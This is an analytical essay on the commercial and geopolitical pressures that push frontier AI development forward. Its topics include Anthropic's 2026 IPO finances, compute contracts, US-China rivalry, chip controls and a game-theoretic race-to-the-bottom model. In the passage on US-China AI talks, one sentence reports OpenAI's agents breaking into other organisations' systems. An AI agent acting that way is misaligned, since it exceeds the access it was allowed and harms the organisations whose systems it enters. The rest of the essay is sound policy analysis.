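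Most of this money comes from customers who pay according to how much they use the models. When Anthropic releases a better model, a customer can give it work the previous one did badly, such as a longer programming job. The model then processes more text, so the customer's bill rises without a new contract. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that, as a result, customers who together spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spend about $900.

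Anthropic told investors that each new version of Claude had boosted sales, and that more than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. It would not necessarily have lost all of that revenue without the new models, because many customers move to the latest version for work they were already paying for. They may have little choice, because Anthropic switches off older models. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the prospectus mentions this risk to customers.

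Better evidence comes from a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with its rivals'. Its revenue grew by 145 per cent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 45 per cent from the second to the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes much of the slowdown to users' dislike of several versions of Claude Opus and to OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. One quarter of data is not enough to separate these causes, and growth of 45 per cent in three months would be extraordinary in almost any other business. Still, the slowdown is what one would expect if sales depend on having one of the best models.

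### Short leads and falling prices

Hürriyet Daily News observes that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long. A company that takes the lead therefore has little time to profit from it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have cheaper competitors close behind them. The two companies sell access to their closed models only through their own services and those of their partners, whereas anyone can download and modify an open model. Epoch AI, a research institute cited by Hürriyet Daily News, estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months on average. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

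The price of any fixed level of capability therefore falls quickly. Processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance cost $17 at the end of 2024 and 50 cents in late 2026, according to figures from the investment research firm Morningstar reported by Hürriyet Daily News. That is a 97 per cent fall, or a halving roughly every four and a half months. A company that kept selling the same capability at the market price would have needed 34 times as much use to earn the same income.

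Developers cut their own prices as well. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80 per cent in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 per cent in September. Anthropic also told investors that Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. A customer who used to pay $1.00 for a task now pays about 60 cents, so Anthropic's revenue from that customer falls unless they run at least two thirds more tasks.

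So far customers have found many more tasks for AI. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that even a 90 per cent price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if use kept growing at its current pace. But an individual company can still lose its share of a growing market. Vercel runs a platform that passes software developers' requests to different models. Open models handled 13 per cent of its text in April 2026 and more than half in August, yet Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. Customers seem to have moved much of their volume to cheap models while paying high prices for work that needed a better one. A company whose models fall behind would have to compete for the low-priced work.

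The risk is smaller for a company whose product is hard to replace. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of 6 to 12 months but that switching costs last longer. Many large customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into their compliance procedures and the systems they use to test and release software, and they would not rebuild these each time a rival took the lead. But many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, and its five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue. Anthropic probably has months, rather than weeks or years, to respond to a better rival.

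### Chips and data centres booked years ahead

Training and running frontier models takes more computing capacity than a supplier can provide at short notice. The supplier has to buy chips, put up buildings and arrange electricity, and wants a customer to commit before it spends the money. Anthropic therefore books much of its capacity years in advance, before it knows how much its own customers will use.

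Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers. That equals nearly 13 years of sales at the company's pace in the first half of 2026, or about six years at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic is therefore relying on growth. The commitments are manageable if revenue keeps rising steeply, but the company still owes the money if revenue stops rising.

Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, report a higher total of up to $807 billion, which includes contracts that Anthropic could cancel. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. It also has a lease with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, which it can end at 90 days' notice from 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the SpaceX payments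 will be about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Anthropic expected that to happen in December 2026. At that rate, six weeks of payments would total about $4.3 billion.

Once a company has signed such a contract, it benefits from using the chips as fully as it can. The same chips can train a larger model, serve existing customers or run safety experiments, so delaying one training run doesn't waste the whole $4.3 billion. The contracts create a stronger incentive in the longer term, because a company that has promised to pay for several times its present capacity needs enough customers to use it, and a more capable model is its best hope of attracting them.

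The suppliers also need a return. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, rent computing capacity to it and resell its models, so they stand to gain or lose in several ways depending on whether it grows. The International Monetary Fund has warned of a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected, in which share prices fall, companies struggle to repay their debts, and revenue they promised one another never arrives.

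### What shareholders expect

Anthropic sold its first shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that this was a record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June. The shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion. By the end of the month, its value had settled at about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

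By a rough calculation, Anthropic's revenue would have to more than triple from its third-quarter rate to justify a value of $1.3 trillion. Suppose the company eventually keeps 30 per cent of its revenue as profit, and investors then pay 20 times its yearly profit for it. It would need a yearly profit of $65 billion, which is about as much as its entire revenue rate in the third quarter, and revenue of about $217 billion. Other assumptions would give different totals, but few reasonable ones would justify that value without growth.

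In mid-August, Anthropic's shareholders were discussing a valuation of $2 trillion. Expectations fell to around $1.3 trillion after growth slowed in the third quarter, though a general fall in AI shares probably contributed. A lower share price matters to managers even if they ignore their own wealth, because the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money, and the shares it offers to staff are worth less.

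Anthropic's shareholders can sell their shares but have limited power over how it is run. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. This structure allows the founders to accept a loss for the sake of safety but does not require it.

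On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over training and release. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. This disclosure tells investors about the risk and gives Anthropic some protection if they later complain.

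### New models help to build the next ones

A developer can use a new model internally before selling it. Its staff can have the model write software, run experiments and look for faults in the next training run. If the new model does this work better than the previous one, each week staff have to wait for it also slows the next project. This gives a company a reason to finish training quickly even when it doesn't plan to release the model soon.

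The size of the effect depends on how much the new model helps. Suppose researchers working on the next project have to wait six weeks for a model that would make them 10 per cent faster. The wait delays the project by about four days. If the model would make them 50 per cent faster, the delay is two weeks. So internal use adds a modest incentive when AI is a useful assistant, and a much stronger one when it does a large part of the research. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", the prospectus's phrase for recursive self-improvement, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

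Scripps News reports that, along with its November delay, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. The wait is short, but it directly restricts internal use, which a delay in public release would not affect.

### What a six-week delay costs

Suppose a company earns revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, close to Anthropic's rate in the third quarter, and has a new model that would add 10 per cent. The model would bring in an extra $6.5 billion a year. If the company delays it by six weeks, it forgoes

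$6.5 billion × 6/52 = $0.75 billion.

The calculation assumes that the whole increase would start on the day of release, and that customers wait for the model and do not go elsewhere. A small change to either assumption matters a good deal:

| What the company would lose by a six-week delay | Revenue forgone |
|---|---|
| A 10 per cent increase in revenue | $0.75 billion |
| A 30 per cent increase in revenue | $2.25 billion |
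| A 10 per cent increase, and 5 per cent of its existing revenue to rivals for a year | $4.0 billion |

The company would lose less profit than the revenue shown here, because it would also save the cost of running the model. Anthropic spent 55 per cent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If every extra dollar of sales cost 55 cents in computing, the first loss in the table would be about $0.34 billion in profit. The true figure is probably higher, because some of that 55 per cent pays for training and would not rise with sales.

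A company like Anthropic can easily afford a loss of this size. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, before the listing, and earned more than $1 billion in interest in six months. The loss of existing customers is more worrying, and accounts for $3.25 billion of the $4.0 billion in the last row. If all the leading companies delayed together, customers would have nowhere better to go and most of that $3.25 billion loss would disappear. The company would still forgo the extra sales from its own model.

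The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November differs somewhat from this example. Anthropic put off pretraining from November to January, so any lost revenue will mostly come later, when the finished model would have gone on sale. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. Amodei has still written of "costly delays". The shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), so investors did not seem very alarmed.

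### Limits on the push

#### Supply

Companies cannot spend money faster than suppliers can provide chips, buildings and power. Anthropic lists a failure to secure enough computing power among its major risks, and the final cost of some of its contracts depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver. When computing power is short, companies must also choose between training the next model and serving customers.

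Scarcity limits how fast the industry can go, but it doesn't make companies want to slow down. It may even make them want to go faster, since a company that expects a shortage has reason to reserve capacity early and then has to pay for it.

#### The rising cost of each generation

To stay ahead, Anthropic has to train each Claude model on more data and with more computing power than the last. The company's operating loss, which excludes financing items, was $2.98 billion in 2024 and $8.06 billion in 2025. If costs kept rising like this and sales did not, Anthropic would have to slow down.

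In 2026, however, sales grew faster than costs. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, but fell from 201 per cent of revenue to 55 per cent. Its operating loss for the first half of 2026 was only $693 million. Many newspapers reported a much larger net loss of $80.7 billion, which came mainly from an accounting charge. The charge arose because Anthropic's value had risen, which increased the value of debt that investors could exchange for shares. Rising costs may therefore slow development in the future, but they have not done so yet.

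#### Investor doubts

Investors have become less willing to assume that spending on AI will pay off. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* describes a worldwide fall in AI and technology shares in the autumn of 2026, as investors worried about debt and doubted that data centres would earn returns quickly enough. Borrowing had also become more expensive. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, points out that stock market investors have limited money and that other technology companies want it too. Meta alone was seeking up to $95 billion from new shares.

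Yet Anthropic completed the largest share sale on record in these conditions. Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Doubts about the industry may make it harder for weaker companies to raise money while investors continue to back the leaders. That would leave fewer competitors but would not necessarily slow development at the frontier.

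#### The case for spending less

A company might earn more if it trained less, because a finished model brings in revenue for as long as customers use it, while the next one is an expense until it is ready. Anthropic could have eliminated its operating loss in the first half of 2026 by cutting its computing bill by about 8 per cent, if the cut had not reduced sales. Fortune recalled in June that Amodei once said he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre. Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors told Moran that the market might be moving from investing in computing "at any cost" to judging companies by the results.

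A company that spends less on training new models saves money at first, but loses income once rivals match its best model and drive down the price. If its rivals also trained less, prices would probably fall more slowly and all of them could profit from their existing models for longer. No company can count on its rivals to do this, so the argument for restraint is stronger for the industry than for any single company.

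#### Reliability and liability

Businesses often hold back from using AI because it makes mistakes or changes too often. According to Rijo, the risks listed in Anthropic's prospectus include confident wrong answers, changing usage limits and the withdrawal of models that customers have built their procedures around. Anthropic's business customers spend less than $75 a month on average for each employee who doesn't write code. Some of these customers might prefer a dependable model that stays the same for two years to a more capable one every few months.

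Customers who want reliable products may buy the newest model if it makes fewer errors. Their demand encourages companies to test and maintain their products carefully, but does not clearly encourage them to build less capable ones.

Legal liability could impose a more direct cost. A coalition of advocacy organisations has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic devotes 94 of the 335 pages of its prospectus to risks, and acknowledges that serious harm from its models could expose it to product liability claims. A company that fears a large award might hold a model back for further tests. But courts are slow, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Liability therefore gives too little protection against the largest harms, which are what people who fear a loss of control worry about most.

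### Whether the push is unstoppable

The commercial evidence suggests that a leading company can wait for weeks and sometimes chooses to, though Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible, partly because of foreign rivals. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training one powerful model over security concerns. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not pace development on its own. About five weeks later, the company postponed its next training run without waiting for anyone else.

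These decisions provide little evidence about the effects of a year's delay. Each company continued to sell other models, and Anthropic had recently updated its best ones. If open models lag by four months, a company that stopped improving its models would face free alternatives of similar quality well before the year ended. At the rate Morningstar measured, the market price of its models' capability would fall by about 85 per cent in twelve months. Loyal customers and a large cash reserve would help, but a company with no other business would find it very hard to pause for that long while its rivals moved ahead.

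If every leading company paused, each would face much less commercial pressure, though smaller developers could still catch up. A collapse in investment could also slow the industry without any decision about safety. The collapse would have to be severe to stop Anthropic, which had $132 billion in hand before receiving about $79 billion from the share sale. State support might also replace some of the private money.

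Several changes over the next few years would show that the push was weakening. Anthropic might earn a smaller share of its revenue from models less than six months old because customers were content with older ones. A company that lost first place might keep its prices and customers for a year. Developers might let computing contracts lapse even though suppliers could deliver, and from 2027 Anthropic's cancellable lease with SpaceX will be an early case to watch. The best evidence would be a leading company holding back a finished model for several months while rivals released theirs, and keeping most of its customers. A fall in share prices would be weaker evidence, because a company can keep training models with money it has already raised.

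## Why governments push development forward

Governments have their own reasons to want more capable AI, and most of those reasons would remain even if AI companies stopped making money. The United States and China matter most because their companies build nearly all the leading models. When American executives say a halt is infeasible, they are thinking mainly of China.

### What governments want from frontier AI

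Armed forces and intelligence agencies want AI that can search satellite images and intercepted messages faster than analysts can, help plan operations, and guide weapons. They also want to decide for themselves how to use it. *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jang, 2026) recounts how Anthropic refused to let the US government use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The government then told the agencies concerned to phase out the company's products. It preferred losing one of the best models available to accepting a supplier's limits, though this doesn't prove that it planned either use.

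A government can use a model that finds software flaws both to repair them and to break into another country's systems. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stresses defence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his view that American laboratories must keep their lead to protect the country against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

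Governments also want economic growth, and they want it to happen at home. Trump told reporters in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Governments also want to avoid relying on a rival for something essential. The United States and its partners can refuse to sell China advanced chips, and China can refuse to sell gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. In the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says both countries want to ensure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them". They also compete to supply other countries. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference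 in July.

Countries can share some of these gains. A new medicine helps American patients just as much if Chinese patients have it too. But a military or cyber advantage is relative to a rival, so a government that wants one has to worry about the rival's progress as well as its own.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for a situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another state feel less safe. The other state responds, and both end up spending more without becoming safer.

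The United States and China could push each other to develop AI faster even if neither government wants domination. In one possible sequence, American officials worry that a Chinese model could find a way into their country's power grid. They encourage American companies to build a better model and bar them from selling China the best chips. Chinese officials cannot tell whether the better model is meant for defence or attack, and they see the chip controls as an attempt to hold China back, so they put more money into Chinese models and chips. American officials take the new spending as proof that they were right to worry, and tighten the controls.

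The scores below, invented for illustration, show why each government might race even if both would prefer that neither did. A higher score means a better outcome for that country.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US slows down | 10 for each | 0 for the US, 8 for China |
| The US races | 8 for the US, 0 for China | 5 for each |

Both governments would rather both slow down, which is worth 10 to each, than both race, which is worth 5, but a government that slows down alone gets nothing. Suppose American officials believe China will slow down with probability *p*, whatever the United States does. Slowing down is then worth 10*p* on average to the United States, and racing is worth 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*). Slowing down is better only if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Chinese officials face the same calculation.

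If officials on both sides decided that a race would probably end in disaster, and scored it at 1 instead of 5, they would need only a 33 per cent chance that the other country would slow down to justify slowing down themselves. But if they scored winning alone at 12 instead of 8, racing would be better whatever the other country did. More trust would not help in that case, and it would take a penalty for racing or a reward for restraint to change the scores.

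#### Whether this describes the United States and China

It does so only if both governments prefer mutual restraint to winning, and Trump has often spoken as if he does not. In September he played down calls to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", the Los Angeles Times reports. On 20 November, however, he told reporters that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed on "joint guardrails". Xi had said in Shenzhen the day before that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither leader gave up anything by making these statements. An offer by either to limit his own country's training runs would be much better evidence that he prefers restraint, but neither has publicly made one.

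Racing also makes sense only if falling behind, even for a few months, would seriously harm a country. Narayanan and Kapoor would doubt this, because they think capability turns into power slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares would question the value of winning, since they expect whoever builds a superintelligence first to die along with everyone else. If either pair is right, a government that races has misjudged its own interests, and better information might change its policy.

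The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is mildest when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when defence is easier than attack. With AI, that distinction is hard to draw, because the same model can repair software or break into it. Outsiders also cannot easily see whether a laboratory has slowed down.

### American policy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to speed up innovation by removing regulation, to build data centres and the power supply for them, and to lead in international diplomacy and security. It also recommended research into interpretability and control, and tests of frontier models for national security risks. The administration included this safety work as part of winning the AI race rather than as a reason to delay development.

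The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, to limit how much computing power Chinese developers and the Chinese military can use. The restrictions depend on other countries, because a Taiwanese company makes most of the chips and a Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

American officials disagree about how strictly to limit chip sales to China. Bessent has called for tighter limits, while the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have favoured sales. Supporters of sales fear that Chinese companies will otherwise develop their own chips, and Trump partly shares this concern. He said in November that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and would accept no sales at all, but he also warned, according to KJZZ, that if America won't sell them, "they'll make them themselves". The most advanced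 chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent ranks in the company's second tier. Trump has suggested allowing sales of the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on this remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). On 16 November, Lutnick's department announced rules against remote access. Exporters now need a licence to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States.

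The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If American rules closed both routes completely and Chinese companies found no substitute, China would have about 60 per cent of the compute in that forecast. But enforcement is unlikely to be perfect, and Chinese companies are already trying to replace American chips with their own.

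### Chinese policy

The Chinese government's best-known AI programme is mostly about putting AI to use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for "AI Plus", a plan to bring AI into research, industry, consumption, public services and government. The plan aims for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

China's official response to Amodei's call to pace AI development was hostile. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt its governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector". Amodei had asked China to cooperate on the pace of development while asking Washington to keep advanced chips away from China. Lee points out that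 this gives Chinese officials an obvious reason to ask what such cooperation would look like.

They rejected Amodei's terms but did not deny the danger. The Los Angeles Times notes that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

### Whether China is racing for the same goal

The Chinese government does not seem to be racing to build superintelligence first, though American politicians often assume it is. Its published targets measure the spread of AI, and it can meet them with models somewhat behind the best. Chinese companies also give away many of their strongest models, which would be odd if the government expected a decisive advantage from keeping the best model to itself. And Bessent describes a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as the Chinese try to build their own chips. A government in a hurry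 to reach superintelligence would presumably want every good chip it could get, but China's seems willing to lose some time to gain independence.

There is also evidence that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, says its goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as an aim in 2025. Chinese companies' use of rented and smuggled chips suggests they want more compute than they can legally buy, though they may need much of it to serve customers. Publishing models also makes sense for a company that is behind and wants to win users, and the company could stop once it caught up.

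American officials also say that Chinese developers are copying leading American models. In April 2026 the White House accused China of taking intellectual property from American laboratories "on an industrial scale". *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Guo said there was no evidence for this. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique.

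Chinese companies appear to be trying to build the most advanced models, while the government puts more weight on adoption and self-sufficiency. That could change quickly, and a model built for business may also have military uses. Fear alone can also drive the security dilemma, because if American officials wrongly believe that China is racing for superintelligence, they will respond much as they would if it were.

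### How far behind China is

Estimates of the American lead over China range from almost nothing to a year. The Los Angeles Times notes that Chinese models are just as capable by some measures, while Amodei puts China 6 to 12 months behind. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson published Epoch AI's estimate of 4 months for open models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the gap on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months.

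These figures measure different things. Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones regardless of country, so its estimate applies to China only because many of the best open models are Chinese. The UK institute looked at one kind of skill. Amodei was judging the two countries as a whole, and his argument works best if the lead is large enough to allow time for safety work but small enough that it could be lost.

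Comparisons of published models also leave out the models companies use internally. If an American company works with a new model for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases its own at once, a four-month gap between their products is really seven months. Distillation can make the gap look smaller too, because a copied model may match the original on common tests but do worse on unfamiliar work. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. Chinese developers have apparently kept the gap between models much smaller by using their compute efficiently, renting or smuggling chips, and learning from American models.

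The size of the lead limits how long one country can slow down alone. If American developers worked at half speed and Chinese developers kept their present pace, a 4-month lead would last 8 months and a 12-month lead would last two years. By the time Chinese developers caught up, the Americans would have delayed their own progress by the length of the original lead. Amodei wants an extra year or two for work on alignment, but even his highest estimate of the lead would provide only one year. A longer delay would need China to slow down too, and he accepts that global pacing requires Chinese cooperation.

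This calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If distillation is as important as American officials claim, a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. That would weaken the case for America to keep up its speed. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, thinks China is too far behind for a slower pace to endanger the Western lead.

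### Talks between the two governments

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House announced they would set up a channel for AI incidents and use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the channel and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, but called it the "China-US AI Dialogue".

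The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagines American or Chinese AI agents accidentally getting into the other country's infrastructure, much as OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems. It is unclear how one government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A hotline might help if both sides had agreed beforehand what counts as an incident and who answers. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. After the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two countries had agreed only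 "in principle" to explore such a mechanism.

In Shenzhen the leaders also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Bessent. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. Trump's "joint guardrails" are even vaguer. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he announced them a day after telling other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. The two positions are compatible if he wants a deal with Xi alone.

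None of these agreements limits how capable a model either country may build. Bessent expected the November talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, which could help both countries without slowing either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead makes him more willing to talk. If Chan is right, a smaller American lead could make an agreement harder to reach, even though the closer race might be more dangerous.

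The two governments do show restraint over trade. On 24 November, a week after threatening to retaliate against the new chip rules, China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was being patient but still had "many options". Such a truce is fairly easy to check, since an American buyer knows whether the gallium has arrived. Either government would find it harder to check whether the other has stopped a training run.

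### Laws and elections as a brake

Some governments restrain AI companies while others urge them on. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $65 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.95 billion. That is more than twice the revenue it would lose if it delayed a model by six weeks and that model added 10 per cent to its revenue. California also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it caps fines at $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of revenue for a company that size.

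The laws discourage hasty releases and give outsiders more information, but they do not directly limit the speed of development, even with the larger fine. A company can comply with most of the requirements by testing and documenting its models while it trains the next one. The Trump administration has opposed binding federal safety rules and relies on a voluntary accord, whose signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

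The November elections will increase political pressure on developers. The Tribune's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* reported that Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 54 Senate seats and two races then undecided. From January they can hold hearings and demand documents. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* adds that Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours, and that Congress is now much less likely to override state AI laws.

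New federal limits are harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need Republican support even if they won both undecided seats, and Trump can veto what passes. Chip export controls are more likely to pass because both parties support them. The new Congress may therefore tighten restrictions on China more easily than on American developers, which could add to the rivalry.

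Resistance to data centres could slow the industry more directly. Mint's *US midterms 2026* (2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, has called for a pause on new projects until the state adopts tougher rules. But companies could build in other states, and analysts cited in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) still expect strong spending on AI in 2027.

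### What would settle whether rivalry rules out a slowdown

The recent American delays are too short to show much. Anthropic put off its next training run by about six weeks, but estimates of the gap with China differ by several months, so nobody could reliably detect the delay's effect on the gap. A delay of six months or more would be informative, particularly if evaluators in both countries ran the same unpublished tests before and after it. If Chinese developers kept up their pace without new American models to learn from, they could overtake a country that slowed down alone. If their progress slowed as well, the United States would have more time than the simple calculation suggests.

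If Chinese training runs were as large as the biggest American ones, or if China stopped publishing its best models, that would suggest it is racing the United States toward the same goal. If China kept buying few American chips and its largest training runs stayed much smaller than American ones, that would strengthen the case that its goal is different.

The best test of whether the United States and China could agree to slow AI development would be a specific offer. The United States could propose a limit on the largest training runs, with inspections in both countries and some relief from chip controls in return. If China refused even with workable inspections, or the United States refused a similar Chinese offer, that would be strong evidence that rivalry rules out an agreed slowdown for now. Until one government makes such an offer, the claim that China would never agree is a prediction.

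## Whether competition lowers safety effort

Customers, investors and foreign rivals all give developers reasons to hurry. A company could still test thoroughly if it were willing to pay for both speed and testing, so this pressure does not necessarily make developers less careful. People who think it does call the result a race to the bottom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a possible race in which one company cuts its safety tests to release a model sooner, its rivals cut theirs to keep up, and all of them end up with less safety than they wanted and in roughly the same competitive positions as before. Amodei believes that a race to the top, in which developers copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers, can counteract this.

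### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the race to the bottom. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

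The teams also differ from a single cautious developer because they care who wins. Enmity, written *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team with enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, and one with enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The result is easiest to derive if the leader chooses its safety level *s* first and the follower then decides whether to overtake.

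If the follower lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*. Holding back is therefore worth *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions than the leader, so its own safety must be just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth almost *s* − Δ. The follower holds back if

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

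The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team wants to change its own choice given the others'. The formula also holds for more than two teams, because a team in third place would have to take even greater risks to get ahead.

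With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is the lead divided by enmity, or 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The follower gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by holding back and slightly less than 0.2 by overtaking, so it holds back. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 by holding back and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake. If enmity rises to 1 and the lead stays the same, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

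The more capable team wins in all of these cases, but the possibility that the follower might get ahead makes the leader take risks it would otherwise avoid.

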